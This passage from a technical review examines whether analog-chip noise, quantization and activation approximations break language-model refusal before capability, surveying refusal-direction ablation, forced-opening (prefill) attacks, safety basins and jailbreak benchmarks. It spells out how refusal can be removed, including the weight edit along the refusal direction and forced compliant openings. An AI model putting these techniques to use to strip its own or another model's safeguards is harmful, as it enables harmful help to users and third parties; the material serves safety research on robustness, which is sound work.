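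There is also evidence that a weight change can damage safety without pointing along the safety update. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues define an alignment direction as the difference in weights between a safe model and an unaligned one. They observed that changes at right angles to this direction rapidly compromised safety. Almost all of a random error is at right angles to any single direction among billions, so the 0.006% figure cannot by itself guarantee that refusal survives. It rebuts only the claim that noise must mask a small update.

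### Refusal in the first few tokens

The first few words of a reply to a harmful request often determine whether the model refuses or complies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their base versions, token by token, and found that safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens. If someone forces the reply to begin with a few compliant words, the model often goes on to comply.

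*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Phi model with forced openings and found that at most 4% of replies were refusals. Almost all the replies were coherent, and harmful content appeared in 48% to 59% of the Qwen model's replies and 13% to 18% of the Phi model's. In Kaya's tests, Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied when it opened the reply itself, but when the first eight tokens were forced, an automated judge found harmful content in 18% of its replies.

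This suggests that noise might undo refusal by changing only the first word of a reply. If "I" became "Sure", the model might go on to comply, much as it does after a forced opening, because a safeguard that acts mainly at the start of a reply can't correct the error later.

But a short decision also gives noise fewer chances to do harm. Suppose that noise causes a serious mistake at 0.2% of tokens and that the model never recovers from one. A refusal that depends on five tokens would survive 99% of the time, compared with only 67% for a mathematical solution that depends on 200 tokens. Real models can correct themselves, and a refusal may be a closer decision than a step in arithmetic. Still, refusal's dependence on a few tokens does not imply that it should fail before long chains of reasoning do.

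The training method also affects how far into a reply safety training reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly models suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 after a standard form of preference training and 9.0 after training in stages, and the models with deeper suppression resisted forced openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state still contains a signal of harm far into a harmful reply, and that the signal becomes clearer as the reply grows. The researchers could read this signal at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model may therefore still have the information needed to refuse after its refusal has failed, even though it does not ordinarily act on that information.

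### Refusal along one direction

At each token, a language model keeps a running list of several thousand activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether refusal depends on one particular direction in that list. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then calculated

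r = (average activations on harmful instructions) − (average activations on harmless instructions)

at each layer and at each position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Using a separate set of instructions, they chose the difference that best controlled refusal while otherwise changing the model little.

They then removed the component along *r* from the models' activations, and refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions fell sharply in models that had refused nearly all of them. When they added *r* to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, the models refused those too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

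The same result is possible with a permanent change to the weights. If r̂ is the direction *r* scaled to length 1, the edit is

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

for every matrix that adds to the running list. The edited matrices can no longer write anything along *r*. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, attack success for Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama 2 7B it rose from zero to 22.6% with the model's usual system prompt, and it was 79.9% without the prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that the edit had minimal effect on other capabilities.

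This is the clearest proof that refusal can fail while capability survives, but the edit was chosen specifically to remove what the matrix writes along *r*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows that writes about equally strongly in every direction, the edit is only 1/64, or 1.6%, of the matrix's norm. Analog noise of 26% is about 17 times as large, but it changes what the matrix writes along *r* by about 26%, the same proportion as in every other direction, rather than removing it. The noise is also as likely to strengthen that component as to weaken it.

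*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested whether adding a direction associated with harm to a model's activations could restore refusal after a forced opening. On 100 prompts, this restored refusal more often than adding a random direction of the same length, by 34 percentage points in one model and 17 in the other. In a related test with a broader set of directions, however, the random control matched between a third and a half of the restored refusals.

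Later work has found more than one direction involved in refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but adding any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, which found families of directions that can each control refusal. If a model can reach refusal by several routes, an error that damages one may leave the others working.

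### Experiments with noisy activations

The most direct support for this view comes from adding noise to a model's activations while leaving its weights unchanged. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) reported that Gaussian noise raised harmful output by as much as 27%, though the typical increase was smaller. The models' chain-of-thought reasoning, in which they write out intermediate steps, remained largely intact.

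*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) is a broader study of seven techniques that speed up a model by calculating its activations less exactly. Four replace complicated functions with polynomials so that the model can run on encrypted data, one sets small activations to zero, and two round the activations to fewer bits. The weights stayed at 16-bit precision throughout, which separates the effect of the activations from that of the weights.

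They measured safety by giving models 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, another standard set, and using a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. Their only measure of capability was perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. The table gives part of their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The error column is calculated from the distributions they fitted to the activations entering the first matrix of each feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of a layer.

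| Technique | Error (% of the activations' standard deviation) | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| Smallest 10% of activations set to zero | 2 | 8.05 | 5.00% |
| Smallest 25% set to zero | 9 | 8.09 | 28.85% |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 27 | 8.57 | 57.12% |
| Smallest 90% set to zero | 75 | 206.47 | 0.02% |
| 8-bit rounding (SmoothQuant) | 8 | 9.56 | 41.92% |
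| 4-bit rounding (SmoothQuant) | 10 | 10.35 | 55.19% |
| Polynomials (BumbleBee) | 7 | 11.28 | 20.56% |

Setting a quarter of the activations to zero hardly changed perplexity, yet the model went from refusing almost all harmful instructions to complying with more than a quarter of them. With 90% set to zero, the attack success rate fell back to nearly zero because the model produced only nonsense. Refusal therefore failed over a range of error levels at which the model could still write useful answers.

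Error size does not explain all of the results. BumbleBee and 8-bit SmoothQuant introduced errors of almost the same size, both here and before the block's last matrix. Yet attacks succeeded about twice as often with SmoothQuant, even though BumbleBee raised perplexity more.

Zhang and colleagues also added random noise of increasing strength to ten models and recorded the noise level at which attack success peaked. Two of the models are strong examples of safety failing before capability. In Llama-2-7B, noise before the first feed-forward matrix raised attack success from 1.3% to 56.7%, while perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91. In Qwen2.5-32B, attack success rose from zero to 37.5% and perplexity from 5.74 to 5.81.

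Other models fit the claim less well. Attack success in Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 69%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as having almost no impact on utility, but perplexity at that point had risen from 8.05 to 14.79. For Phi-3-mini, the model in the analog simulations by Büchel and colleagues, attack success peaked at 83% and perplexity rose from 6.71 to 24.79. These peaks are also worst cases, since the researchers searched for the most damaging noise level for each model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a weak test of capability, because a model could keep it nearly constant while losing its ability to solve multi-step problems.

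Zhang and colleagues found that noise in the first few layers caused most of the damage, while noise confined to later layers had little effect. They also compared the first layer's activations on harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-2-7B. The two groups formed separate clusters without noise but overlapped with it. This would suggest that noise made the model less able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and didn't just raise its threshold for refusing. But this can't be confirmed from the model's behavior without measuring how often it refuses harmless prompts.

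### How activation noise compares with a chip's errors

The noise that caused the peak in Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 0.075, about 21% of the activations' standard deviation of about 0.35. Adding 21% random noise to a matrix's inputs changes its output roughly as much as adding the same relative noise to its weights. By this measure, the noise was similar in size to the programming noise of an analog chip.

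Programming noise is fixed, whereas the noise in these activation experiments more closely resembles read noise or errors in the circuits that deliver and collect the signals. Analog chips also have errors in the matrices of the attention layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues added noise only in the feed-forward blocks. The effect of these additional errors is hard to predict. They could damage refusal more, but they could also ruin the model's writing at lower noise levels, leaving a smaller range in which it gives coherent harmful help.

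The result for 8-bit rounding seems especially relevant because many analog chips round their inputs to 8 bits. If an input converter covers 15 standard deviations on each side of zero, rounding causes an error of about 3.4% of the activations' standard deviation. The 8-bit technique in the table had an error of 8%, and it raised perplexity by 1.5, twice the increase Liu and colleagues measured for 4-bit weights in Llama-3-8B. A well-calibrated converter should therefore do less damage than the 42% attack success suggests. But attack success rose to 5% even when the error was only 2%, which is a reason to test the converters separately from the weights.

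### Experiments with noisy weights

Liu and colleagues come closer to an analog chip, because they added Gaussian noise to all of a model's weights. They tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and also applied 4-bit rounding and noise in the activations. Their diagnosis is that safety training may leave a model close to a sharp boundary between refusal and compliance, so that a small movement of the weights takes it across. They express this as a gap:

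gap(θ) = average of f(θ + ρv) − f(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, *f* is the loss that safety training minimizes, *v* is random noise and ρ sets its strength. A large gap means that the model meets its safety objective at its exact weights but does much worse on average at nearby ones. Their proposed remedy is a short extra round of training with randomly perturbed weights.

Their measurements are more mixed than the diagnosis suggests. They used harmful requests from HarmBench and scored the replies in three ways: with HarmBench's own classifier, with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether the reply opened with a stock refusal phrase. For capability they averaged accuracy over 11 benchmark tasks. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

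| Perturbation | Benchmark accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench classifier | Attack success, Llama Guard | Attack success, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
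| Activation noise, 10% | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |

Every perturbation made the model less safe, but weight noise also made it less capable. At level 2, benchmark accuracy fell by 7.8 points. Attack success rose by 6 points according to the HarmBench classifier and by 14 or 15 points according to the other two measures. So whether safety degraded faster than capability depends on how one scores the replies.

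The results for Qwen2-7B help in choosing between the measures of attack success. When Liu and colleagues rounded the model's weights and activations to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 7.6 to more than 3,200, so it was evidently producing nonsense. The search for refusal phrases still gave an attack success rate of 100% and Llama Guard gave 72%, while the HarmBench classifier gave zero. The first two measures can therefore count unintelligible text from badly damaged models as successful attacks. Weight noise at level 2 raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 8.3 to 20.8, so unintelligible text may also explain some of the increase on those two measures.

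The broken Qwen model still scored 31% on the benchmarks, presumably because many of the tasks allow lucky guesses. If a model that knows nothing would score roughly 31%, then Llama-3-8B lost 7.8 of the 37 points that reflected real ability, or about 21%. By the HarmBench classifier, the share of requests it resisted fell from 89.3% to 83.3%, a relative loss of about 7%. On this reading, random weight noise harmed capability more than safety. The 4-bit copy shows the opposite pattern, since attack success rose by 10 points while accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

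The Qwen2-7B results give even less support to the idea that weight noise removes refusal first. At level 2, benchmark accuracy fell from 68.4% to 59.6%, and attack success, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, fell from 29.7% to 24.9%. Attack success may have fallen because the damaged model gave less useful help of any kind. At level 1, attack success rose by less than 2 percentage points, while accuracy fell by more than 3.

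Liu and colleagues do not state the unit of their noise levels, so this weight noise is difficult to match to a chip's. A literal standard deviation of 1 would overwhelm a language model's weights, which are mostly small fractions. The loss of capability allows a rough comparison instead. Llama-3-8B lost about eight points of average accuracy at level 2, and Phi-3-mini lost about the same when Büchel and colleagues simulated the noise of IBM's chip. However, the models and benchmarks differ, and the chip's noise depends on the size of each weight, whereas Liu and colleagues added the same amount to all weights. Kaya similarly criticizes earlier noise experiments, including the one by Shahani and colleagues, for not matching the noise to the error of a real quantized model.

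Capability can also collapse under modest weight noise. Altaf measured how far post-training had moved each weight matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, then added random noise of the same size to the base model. The base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The same noise reduced the accuracy of the finished instruction-tuned model from 64.5% to 11.9%. Across the seven pairs of models in this part of the study, post-training changes were between 1% and 13% of the weights' size, well below the estimated programming noise of an analog chip. Larger models seem to tolerate more noise. But if a model this small still refused some harmful requests after losing most of its accuracy in mathematics, its capability would have failed before its refusal.

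## The view that random noise leaves refusal intact

Altaf's small model lost nearly all its accuracy in mathematics to noise no larger than the changes that post-training makes. Refusal can be much harder to disturb. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four chat models and found that moderate amounts left refusal almost unchanged. They called the region of weights where this holds a safety basin, and found that refusal collapsed abruptly outside it. If their finding carries over to analog hardware, a model on a chip with purely random errors should keep refusing as long as the errors leave its weights inside the basin.

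### Measuring the basin

Peng and colleagues start from a model's weights θ, choose a random direction *d*, and move the weights along it:

f(α) = S(θ + α·d)

Here α sets how far the weights move, and *S* is a safety score. They use the attack success rate, so a lower score is safer. To choose *d*, they draw a random number from a bell curve for every weight and then rescale these numbers layer by layer:

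d_i = (r_i / ‖r_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖

where r_i stands for the random numbers for layer *i*, θ_i for the layer's weights, and the double bars for the Frobenius norm. The rescaling gives the noise in each layer the same norm as the layer itself, so α is simply the relative weight error. At α = 0.25, the noise is 25% of the size of every layer. In a layer whose weights have a typical size of 0.02, each weight then moves by about 0.005. A negative α applies the same pattern with all its signs reversed, which is just as likely to occur by chance.

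The four models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built on Llama 2's pretrained weights. The researchers varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps, so neighboring copies differed by about 5% of the weights' size. They gave each copy the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench and searched its replies for stock refusal phrases.

Before any noise was added, the models complied with between 0.19% and 2.5% of the 520 AdvBench requests. Attack success hardly changed near the original weights, but farther out it rose to its maximum over a short distance, which Peng and colleagues compare to a step. All four models had a basin, though its depth and width varied. The same shape appeared when the researchers replaced the phrase search with the safety classifier Llama Guard 2, and when they used a different set of requests based on Meta's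 and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses.

They also moved Llama 2's weights in a straight line from the pretrained model to the chat model, and attack success was again flat near the chat model. This surprised them because a little fine-tuning can undo refusal, which had suggested that a safety-trained model sits at a sharp point. The result is also hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' diagnosis that safety training leaves a model close to a sharp boundary, at least for plain harmful requests and random errors.

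### Where a chip's noise falls

The programming noise of IBM's phase-change chip corresponds to an α of roughly 0.17 to 0.26. Peng and colleagues publish sample replies from Llama 2 at almost exactly the upper end of that range. The two prompts were a question about how much a company spent over two years if it spent $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second, and a request for a tutorial on creating and distributing computer viruses.

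| α | Arithmetic question | Request for a virus tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| −0.25 | Correct answer, $12,000 | Complies |
| 0 | Correct answer, $12,000 | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Calls the question unclear | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |

With one pattern of 25% noise, the model could still do arithmetic but no longer refused, while reversing the pattern preserved its refusal but caused it to make mistakes in the arithmetic. Two replies to each prompt are too few to establish how often either outcome occurs, but they show that an error of this size is no longer safely inside Llama 2's basin. Near the basin's edge, the size of the noise does not determine which behavior fails. In a batch of chips with errors this large, some copies might resemble the second row of results in the table more than the third, and a tester who examined only one chip could conclude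 either that refusal survives or that it doesn't.

The first step in the compliant reply is to identify the needs of the person or organization the user is trying to help, which reads more like business advice than instructions for a virus. A phrase search counts the reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The model had clearly stopped refusing, but it may not have been able to give much dangerous help.

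Peng and colleagues checked whether perturbed models could still write by measuring the perplexity of Llama 2 on 80 conversation prompts. Perplexity stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction. Between the edge of the basin and 0.4, the model therefore wrote fluently but no longer refused reliably. The first view predicts this outcome, and here random weight noise produced it. The safety basin therefore supports the second view only for errors smaller than the basin's width.

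### Depth and width

To compare models, Peng and colleagues proposed a safety score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)] over the copies for which S(α) is below 100

They sample α evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and average the result over three random directions. In a test with eight directions, the average over three was close to the average over all eight. Llama 3 scored 90.40 with Llama 2's system prompt, Llama 2 scored 85.32, and Mistral and Vicuna scored lower.

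The VISAGE score measures how deep a basin is, not how wide. A model that refuses every harmful request up to an α of 0.1 and complies with all of them beyond it would score 100, and so would a model whose basin extends to 0.4, because the formula leaves out copies with an attack success rate of 100%. Width is the more useful measure for analog hardware, since at the chip's noise level the first model would never refuse and the second always would. Peng and colleagues designed VISAGE to predict how easily fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, and they suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

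Llama 2's score also implies that refusal drops steeply at the edge, but not quite all at once. The unperturbed model complied with almost nothing, but attack success averaged about 15% over the copies that the formula counts, so some copies must have lost only part of their refusal.

System prompts changed the scores considerably. Removing the system prompt from Mistral version 0.1 lowered its VISAGE score from 74.11 to 20.78, while replacing it with Llama 2's, which tells the model to avoid harmful and illegal content, raised the score to 85.66. An operator could in principle use such a prompt to protect a model running on a noisy chip. But Llama 2's prompt did not help every model, although Peng and colleagues describe its benefit as universal. Mistral version 0.2 scored 82.04 with its own default prompt and only 73.69 with Llama 2's.

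The experiments did not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Llama 2's prompt may deepen a basin simply by making a model refuse more of everything, as it did in the XSTest results. A noisy copy could also get worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a lower threshold for refusal could hide this.

### Four abilities under the same noise

A safety basin alone cannot show whether refusal fails before capability. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, compared the two directly by adding the same Gaussian noise to models' weights and testing them on four benchmarks. MMLU tested basic capability with multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. GSM8K tested school mathematics, HumanEval tested the writing of short computer programs, and AdvBench again measured refusal.

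They found that every ability has a basin, not only refusal. A model performs almost identically within a basin, and the ability collapses beyond it. In their account, pretraining creates a basin of basic capability, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for skills such as mathematics, coding and safety. If this nesting holds, random noise should not destroy a model's basic abilities while leaving refusal intact. Refusal could fail at the same noise level as basic capability or at a lower one.

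In the Llama and Qwen models, refusal survived about as much noise as basic capability did. In Mistral, refusal had a much smaller basin and failed well before the model lost its general knowledge. This fits other results for Mistral models, which refused few unsafe XSTest prompts without safety instructions. Peng and colleagues also found that Mistral depended heavily on a system prompt. Weakly trained refusal may tolerate less noise.

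The size of the change from post-training does not obviously explain the difference. In Wang's measurements, post-training changed both a Mistral model and Qwen2.5-7B far less than it changed Llama-3.1-8B. If the size of the change determined the width of the basin, Qwen's refusals should have been nearly as vulnerable as Mistral's.

Coding could plausibly fail at lower noise levels than refusal, because a program usually has to be right in every line to pass its tests, whereas a refusal may depend on a handful of tokens. If so, the answer to the main question would depend on which capability is tested. For the same Llama or Qwen model, researchers could find that refusal is as robust as capability if they tested MMLU, but more robust if they tested programming.

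Larger models tolerated more noise in both papers. Chen and colleagues report that basins widen with model size, and Peng and colleagues found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one. Altaf's result fits this pattern, since the model tested had only 0.6 billion weights. The trend is unhelpful for analog hardware, at least for now, because the chips' limited capacity favors small models. Further training can also widen a basin, so size is not the only factor.

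### Converting the noise levels

Chen and colleagues describe their noise by a single standard deviation σ for all weights, rather than relative to the size of the weights in each layer. Comparing it with a chip's noise requires dividing σ by the typical (root-mean-square) size of a weight. That size varies between models and layers, but 0.02 is a reasonable value for illustration because developers often start training with random weights of about that size.

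| Noise, σ | Relative error if a typical weight is 0.01 | If it is 0.02 | If it is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.003 | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.03 | 300% | 150% | 75% |

With typical weights of 0.02, the chip's noise of 17% to 26% corresponds to a σ between about 0.0034 and 0.0052.

Chen and colleagues support their claim of a flat region in Qwen2.5-7B with a statistical test at the 99% confidence level, using noise with a σ of 0.01. If a typical weight is 0.02, this is a relative error of 50%, twice the chip's noise, so the model's safety would survive on the chip by a wide margin. But the paper also gives this noise level as 0.003 in a later section and 0.03 in an appendix. In its table of raw scores, safety stays at its maximum of 1 only up to a σ of 0.001.

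The experiments by Peng and colleagues help in judging these values. Noise of more than half the weights' size completely broke all four of their models. A σ of 0.03 would exceed this limit for any typical weight in the table, so it is hard to believe that this level is harmless. A σ of 0.003 would fit their results better, but at 15% of a typical weight's size it would fall just below the chip's range. A σ of 0.001 would be only 5%. The comparison between abilities is therefore more useful than the absolute width of the basin, and it is uncertain whether a phase-change chip would keep Qwen2.5-7B inside the basin.

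### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

The two papers differ on whether capability also has a basin. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 on three MMLU subjects and saw scores change gradually, without the flat floor and steep edge of the safety results. They concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues found basins for all four abilities and attribute the disagreement to scoring. A likelihood score depends on how much probability a model gives to the right answer, so it can change while the final answer, and therefore a right-or-wrong score, stays the same.

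Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the right one leads by *m* on the scale that the model converts into probabilities. The probability of the right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and the model answers correctly whenever *m* is above zero. Noise that gradually erodes the lead would have this effect:

| Lead, m | Probability of the right answer | Right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|
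| 4 | 98% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1 |
| −0.2 | 45% | 0 |

As noise increases, the probability declines from the start, while the right-or-wrong score stays perfect and then drops to zero. Refusal scores are normally right-or-wrong. A researcher who compared them with likelihood scores for capability would see refusal hold steady and then collapse while capability declined gradually, even if noise affected the model in the same way in both cases.

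The mix of questions may also contribute. An average of right-or-wrong scores drops steeply only if most questions fail at about the same noise level. AdvBench requests may do so because they resemble one another and models refuse nearly all of them confidently. MMLU questions range from trivial to impossible for a model of this size, so they would fail at different noise levels.

Some of the variation that Peng and colleagues saw was probably chance. Llama 2's abstract algebra score peaked at α = 0.2, but noise of that size is unlikely to have improved its algebra. The subject has only 100 test questions, so a score of around 30% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The noise level at which each curve falls matters more than its shape for telling which ability fails first, and Chen and colleagues have the better evidence on that.

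### Random directions and the worst direction

A basin that is wide in random directions can be very narrow in a few particular ones. Chen and colleagues call the behavior along most directions the most-case landscape and the behavior along the most damaging direction the worst-case landscape. Near a well-trained model, a common approximation for the increase in loss is

increase ≈ ½ (h_1·e_1² + h_2·e_2² + … + h_n·e_n²)

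where e_1 is the part of the weight error that lies along the first direction, h_1 is how sharply the loss curves along that direction, and so on for all *n* directions.

In a hypothetical model with a million directions, suppose one has a curvature of 1,000 and each of the others has a curvature of 0.001. A random error spreads almost evenly over all of them, so only a millionth of its squared size falls on the sharp direction. An error of the same size entirely along the sharp direction would raise the loss about 500,000 times as much, and one about 700 times smaller would do as much damage as the random error. Deliberately placed errors can therefore be far more harmful than random ones, and measuring a basin with random noise does not show that the model can withstand them.

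Yang and colleagues found that changes at right angles to the alignment direction damage safety. The same distinction explains why this finding doesn't imply that random noise is dangerous too. The harmful changes they measured came from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmful examples. These changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with the alignment direction (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction), compared with 0.0085 for random changes.

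Both figures are so close to zero that more than 99.99% of the squared size of either change is perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the harmful direction is special, and it may be. But being perpendicular can't be what makes a change dangerous, because random changes are also almost entirely perpendicular and leave safety intact over a considerable range. Fine-tuning on harmful examples is dangerous because it changes the model in one of the rare damaging directions.

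Random errors could also hit such a direction by bad luck, and a small number of draws cannot exclude this. If *N* random draws all leave refusal intact, one can be 99% confident only that the share of draws that would damage it is below

1 − 0.01^(1/N)

For the eight directions in the stability test by Peng and colleagues, this limit would be 44% even if every one had been harmless. Getting the limit below 1% takes 459 draws without a failure, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 4,600. These limits don't depend on any assumptions about the model. With billions of weights, the effects of random errors tend to average out, so the true share is probably far smaller well inside the basin. That argument is weaker near the edge, as Llama 2's opposite failures at −0.25 and 0.25 suggest.

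### Easy requests and borderline ones

AdvBench requests, such as the one for a virus tutorial, are blunt, and safety-trained models refuse almost all of them. These refusals may be secure enough that noise can weaken them considerably before any of them fails. Suppose that noise moves each request toward or away from the refusal threshold by a random amount with a standard deviation of one unit. A request that starts four units on the refusing side would cross the threshold about three times in 100,000, while a subtler request that starts one unit away would cross it 16% of the time. Blunt requests would therefore produce a flat basin at a noise level that had already undone many refusals of subtler ones.

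The HarmBench requests that Liu and colleagues used were evidently harder for Llama-3-8B to refuse than the AdvBench requests, since the unperturbed model already complied with about a tenth of them. Compliance rose modestly under weight noise, as one would expect if noise mostly affects requests near the threshold between refusal and compliance, so the result does not contradict the flat basin on AdvBench.

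Jailbreak prompts gave the opposite result. Peng and colleagues used prompts from the public collection JailbreakBench that other researchers had developed to work against Llama 2 or Vicuna. Some slightly perturbed copies of these models resisted the prompts much better than the originals did. The evidence for Llama 2 is weak because the collection had only six suitable prompts, four of which worked on the unperturbed model. With six prompts, each one changes the attack success rate by almost 17 percentage points.

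Much of this may come from how researchers select jailbreak prompts. They search for wording that gets past a particular model's refusal, often only barely, and keep what succeeds. A random change to the weights can make such a prompt fail, but it can't make a successful prompt more successful. Nearly all AdvBench requests fail without noise, so noise can raise their success rate but hardly lower it. The two findings are compatible with noise that pushes requests toward refusal and compliance equally and gives the model no general protection.

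Testing a chip with old jailbreaks that worked on the digital model would tend to make the analog copy look safer than it is, because nobody has adapted those prompts to its weights. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers could develop prompts that work on both the original model and several perturbed copies.

Because the phrase search tends to count nonsense as a successful attack, the high attack success at an α of 0.5 partly reflects models that could no longer write coherently. The search can also make a model look safer than it is. When Peng and colleagues tested the pretrained version of Llama 2 with the chat model's prompt format, the model sometimes repeated its system prompt, and the search wrongly counted the repeated text as a refusal. The same error would occur with a damaged copy that repeated its safety instructions.

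### Gaussian noise and a chip's noise

Neither paper distributes errors the way a chip does. Peng and colleagues give every layer the same relative error, and Chen and colleagues give every weight the same absolute error. On the IBM chip, the absolute error grows with the weight, and a single outlier can raise the relative error of a whole matrix by half. A model with an average error of 25% could therefore have some matrices near 40%, the level at which Llama 2 began to lose fluency when all its layers were affected. Whether refusal would suffer depends on which matrices these are.

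The papers also tested only fixed noise in the weights, without read noise or converter errors. Read noise partly averages out over many multiplications, but conductance drift is a bigger problem for this view. The part of the drift that all chips of a design share moves the weights in a single direction, and a basin measured along random directions doesn't show how far a model can safely move in that direction.

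## The view that each particular error has its own effect

4-bit rounding follows a fixed pattern, as does the shared part of conductance drift. Some evidence suggests that an error's pattern determines its effect on refusal. Two errors of the same size can shift the same model's refusal rate in opposite directions, and neither an error's size nor how much it reduces capability predicts its effect on refusal.

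Most of this evidence comes from Kaya's study of 4-bit copies of three small chat models. The study used only digital hardware, so applying its results to analog chips is an inference. Its strength is its controls, which are artificial errors as large as the real rounding error. These should change a model's behavior in the same way as the rounding error if refusal depends only on the error's size, but not if it depends on the error's pattern.

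### How the comparison worked

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In the main 4-bit copies, each group of 64 weights had its own scale. Each original model and its copy answered the same prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and Kaya compared their answers prompt by prompt. The shift is the difference between the two models' compliance rates. The churn is the share of prompts on which the label changed, in either direction.

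In the forced-start test, each model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply written by a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed. In the free-start test, it received 400 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and began the reply itself. A larger language model judged whether each reply complied with the request. For the forced-start test, Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which copy had written each reply.

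### Why labels change without a net effect

Before testing 4-bit rounding, Kaya measured how much the labels change under 8-bit rounding, an error that should be too small to matter. The 8-bit copies gave almost exactly the same probability as the originals to a set of reference replies, yet only 7% to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the original's token for token. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. Compliance rates shifted by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, which chance could explain. Running an original twice gave identical text, so the software did not cause the changes.

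A simple model explains how so many labels can change while the rate does not. Let *m* be the margin by which a model favors refusing a request over complying with it, and suppose that an error in the weights adds a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. The decision flips if this amount outweighs the margin, which has the probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A request with no margin flips half the time, and one with a margin of 3σ flips about once in 740 times. Almost all flips are therefore close decisions. If about as many close decisions lie on the complying side as on the refusing side, the flips cancel out.

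*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applied this formula to reward models, which score answers so that a developer can tell which of two is better. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89% of flips were comparisons with a margin below 2σ. The formula was less accurate for some language models used as judges, because they also reversed decisions that had looked secure. For one judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, and 37.6% did. It may similarly underestimate how often refusals flip, since a small error can change an early token and, as a result, the rest of the reply.

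The same cancellation occurs in tasks other than refusal. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied models that choose one option from a fixed list. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-weight model made 436 decisions worse and about 430 better, for a net loss of six correct answers. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while overall scores stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), easier tasks generally had fewer changed answers, as the margin model would predict.

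Some decisions change even when the weights do not. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that restarting a server with the same model and settings changed up to 0.9% of decisions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work by Larsen in which randomly sampling tokens reversed a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts.

Each copy complies with some requests that its original refused. But a tester cannot conclude that analog hardware weakened refusal just because it changed whether the model refused a tenth of harmful prompts. The tester would also need to know how many responses changed in each direction, and how many would have changed under a harmless error such as 8-bit rounding.

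### Two shifts in opposite directions

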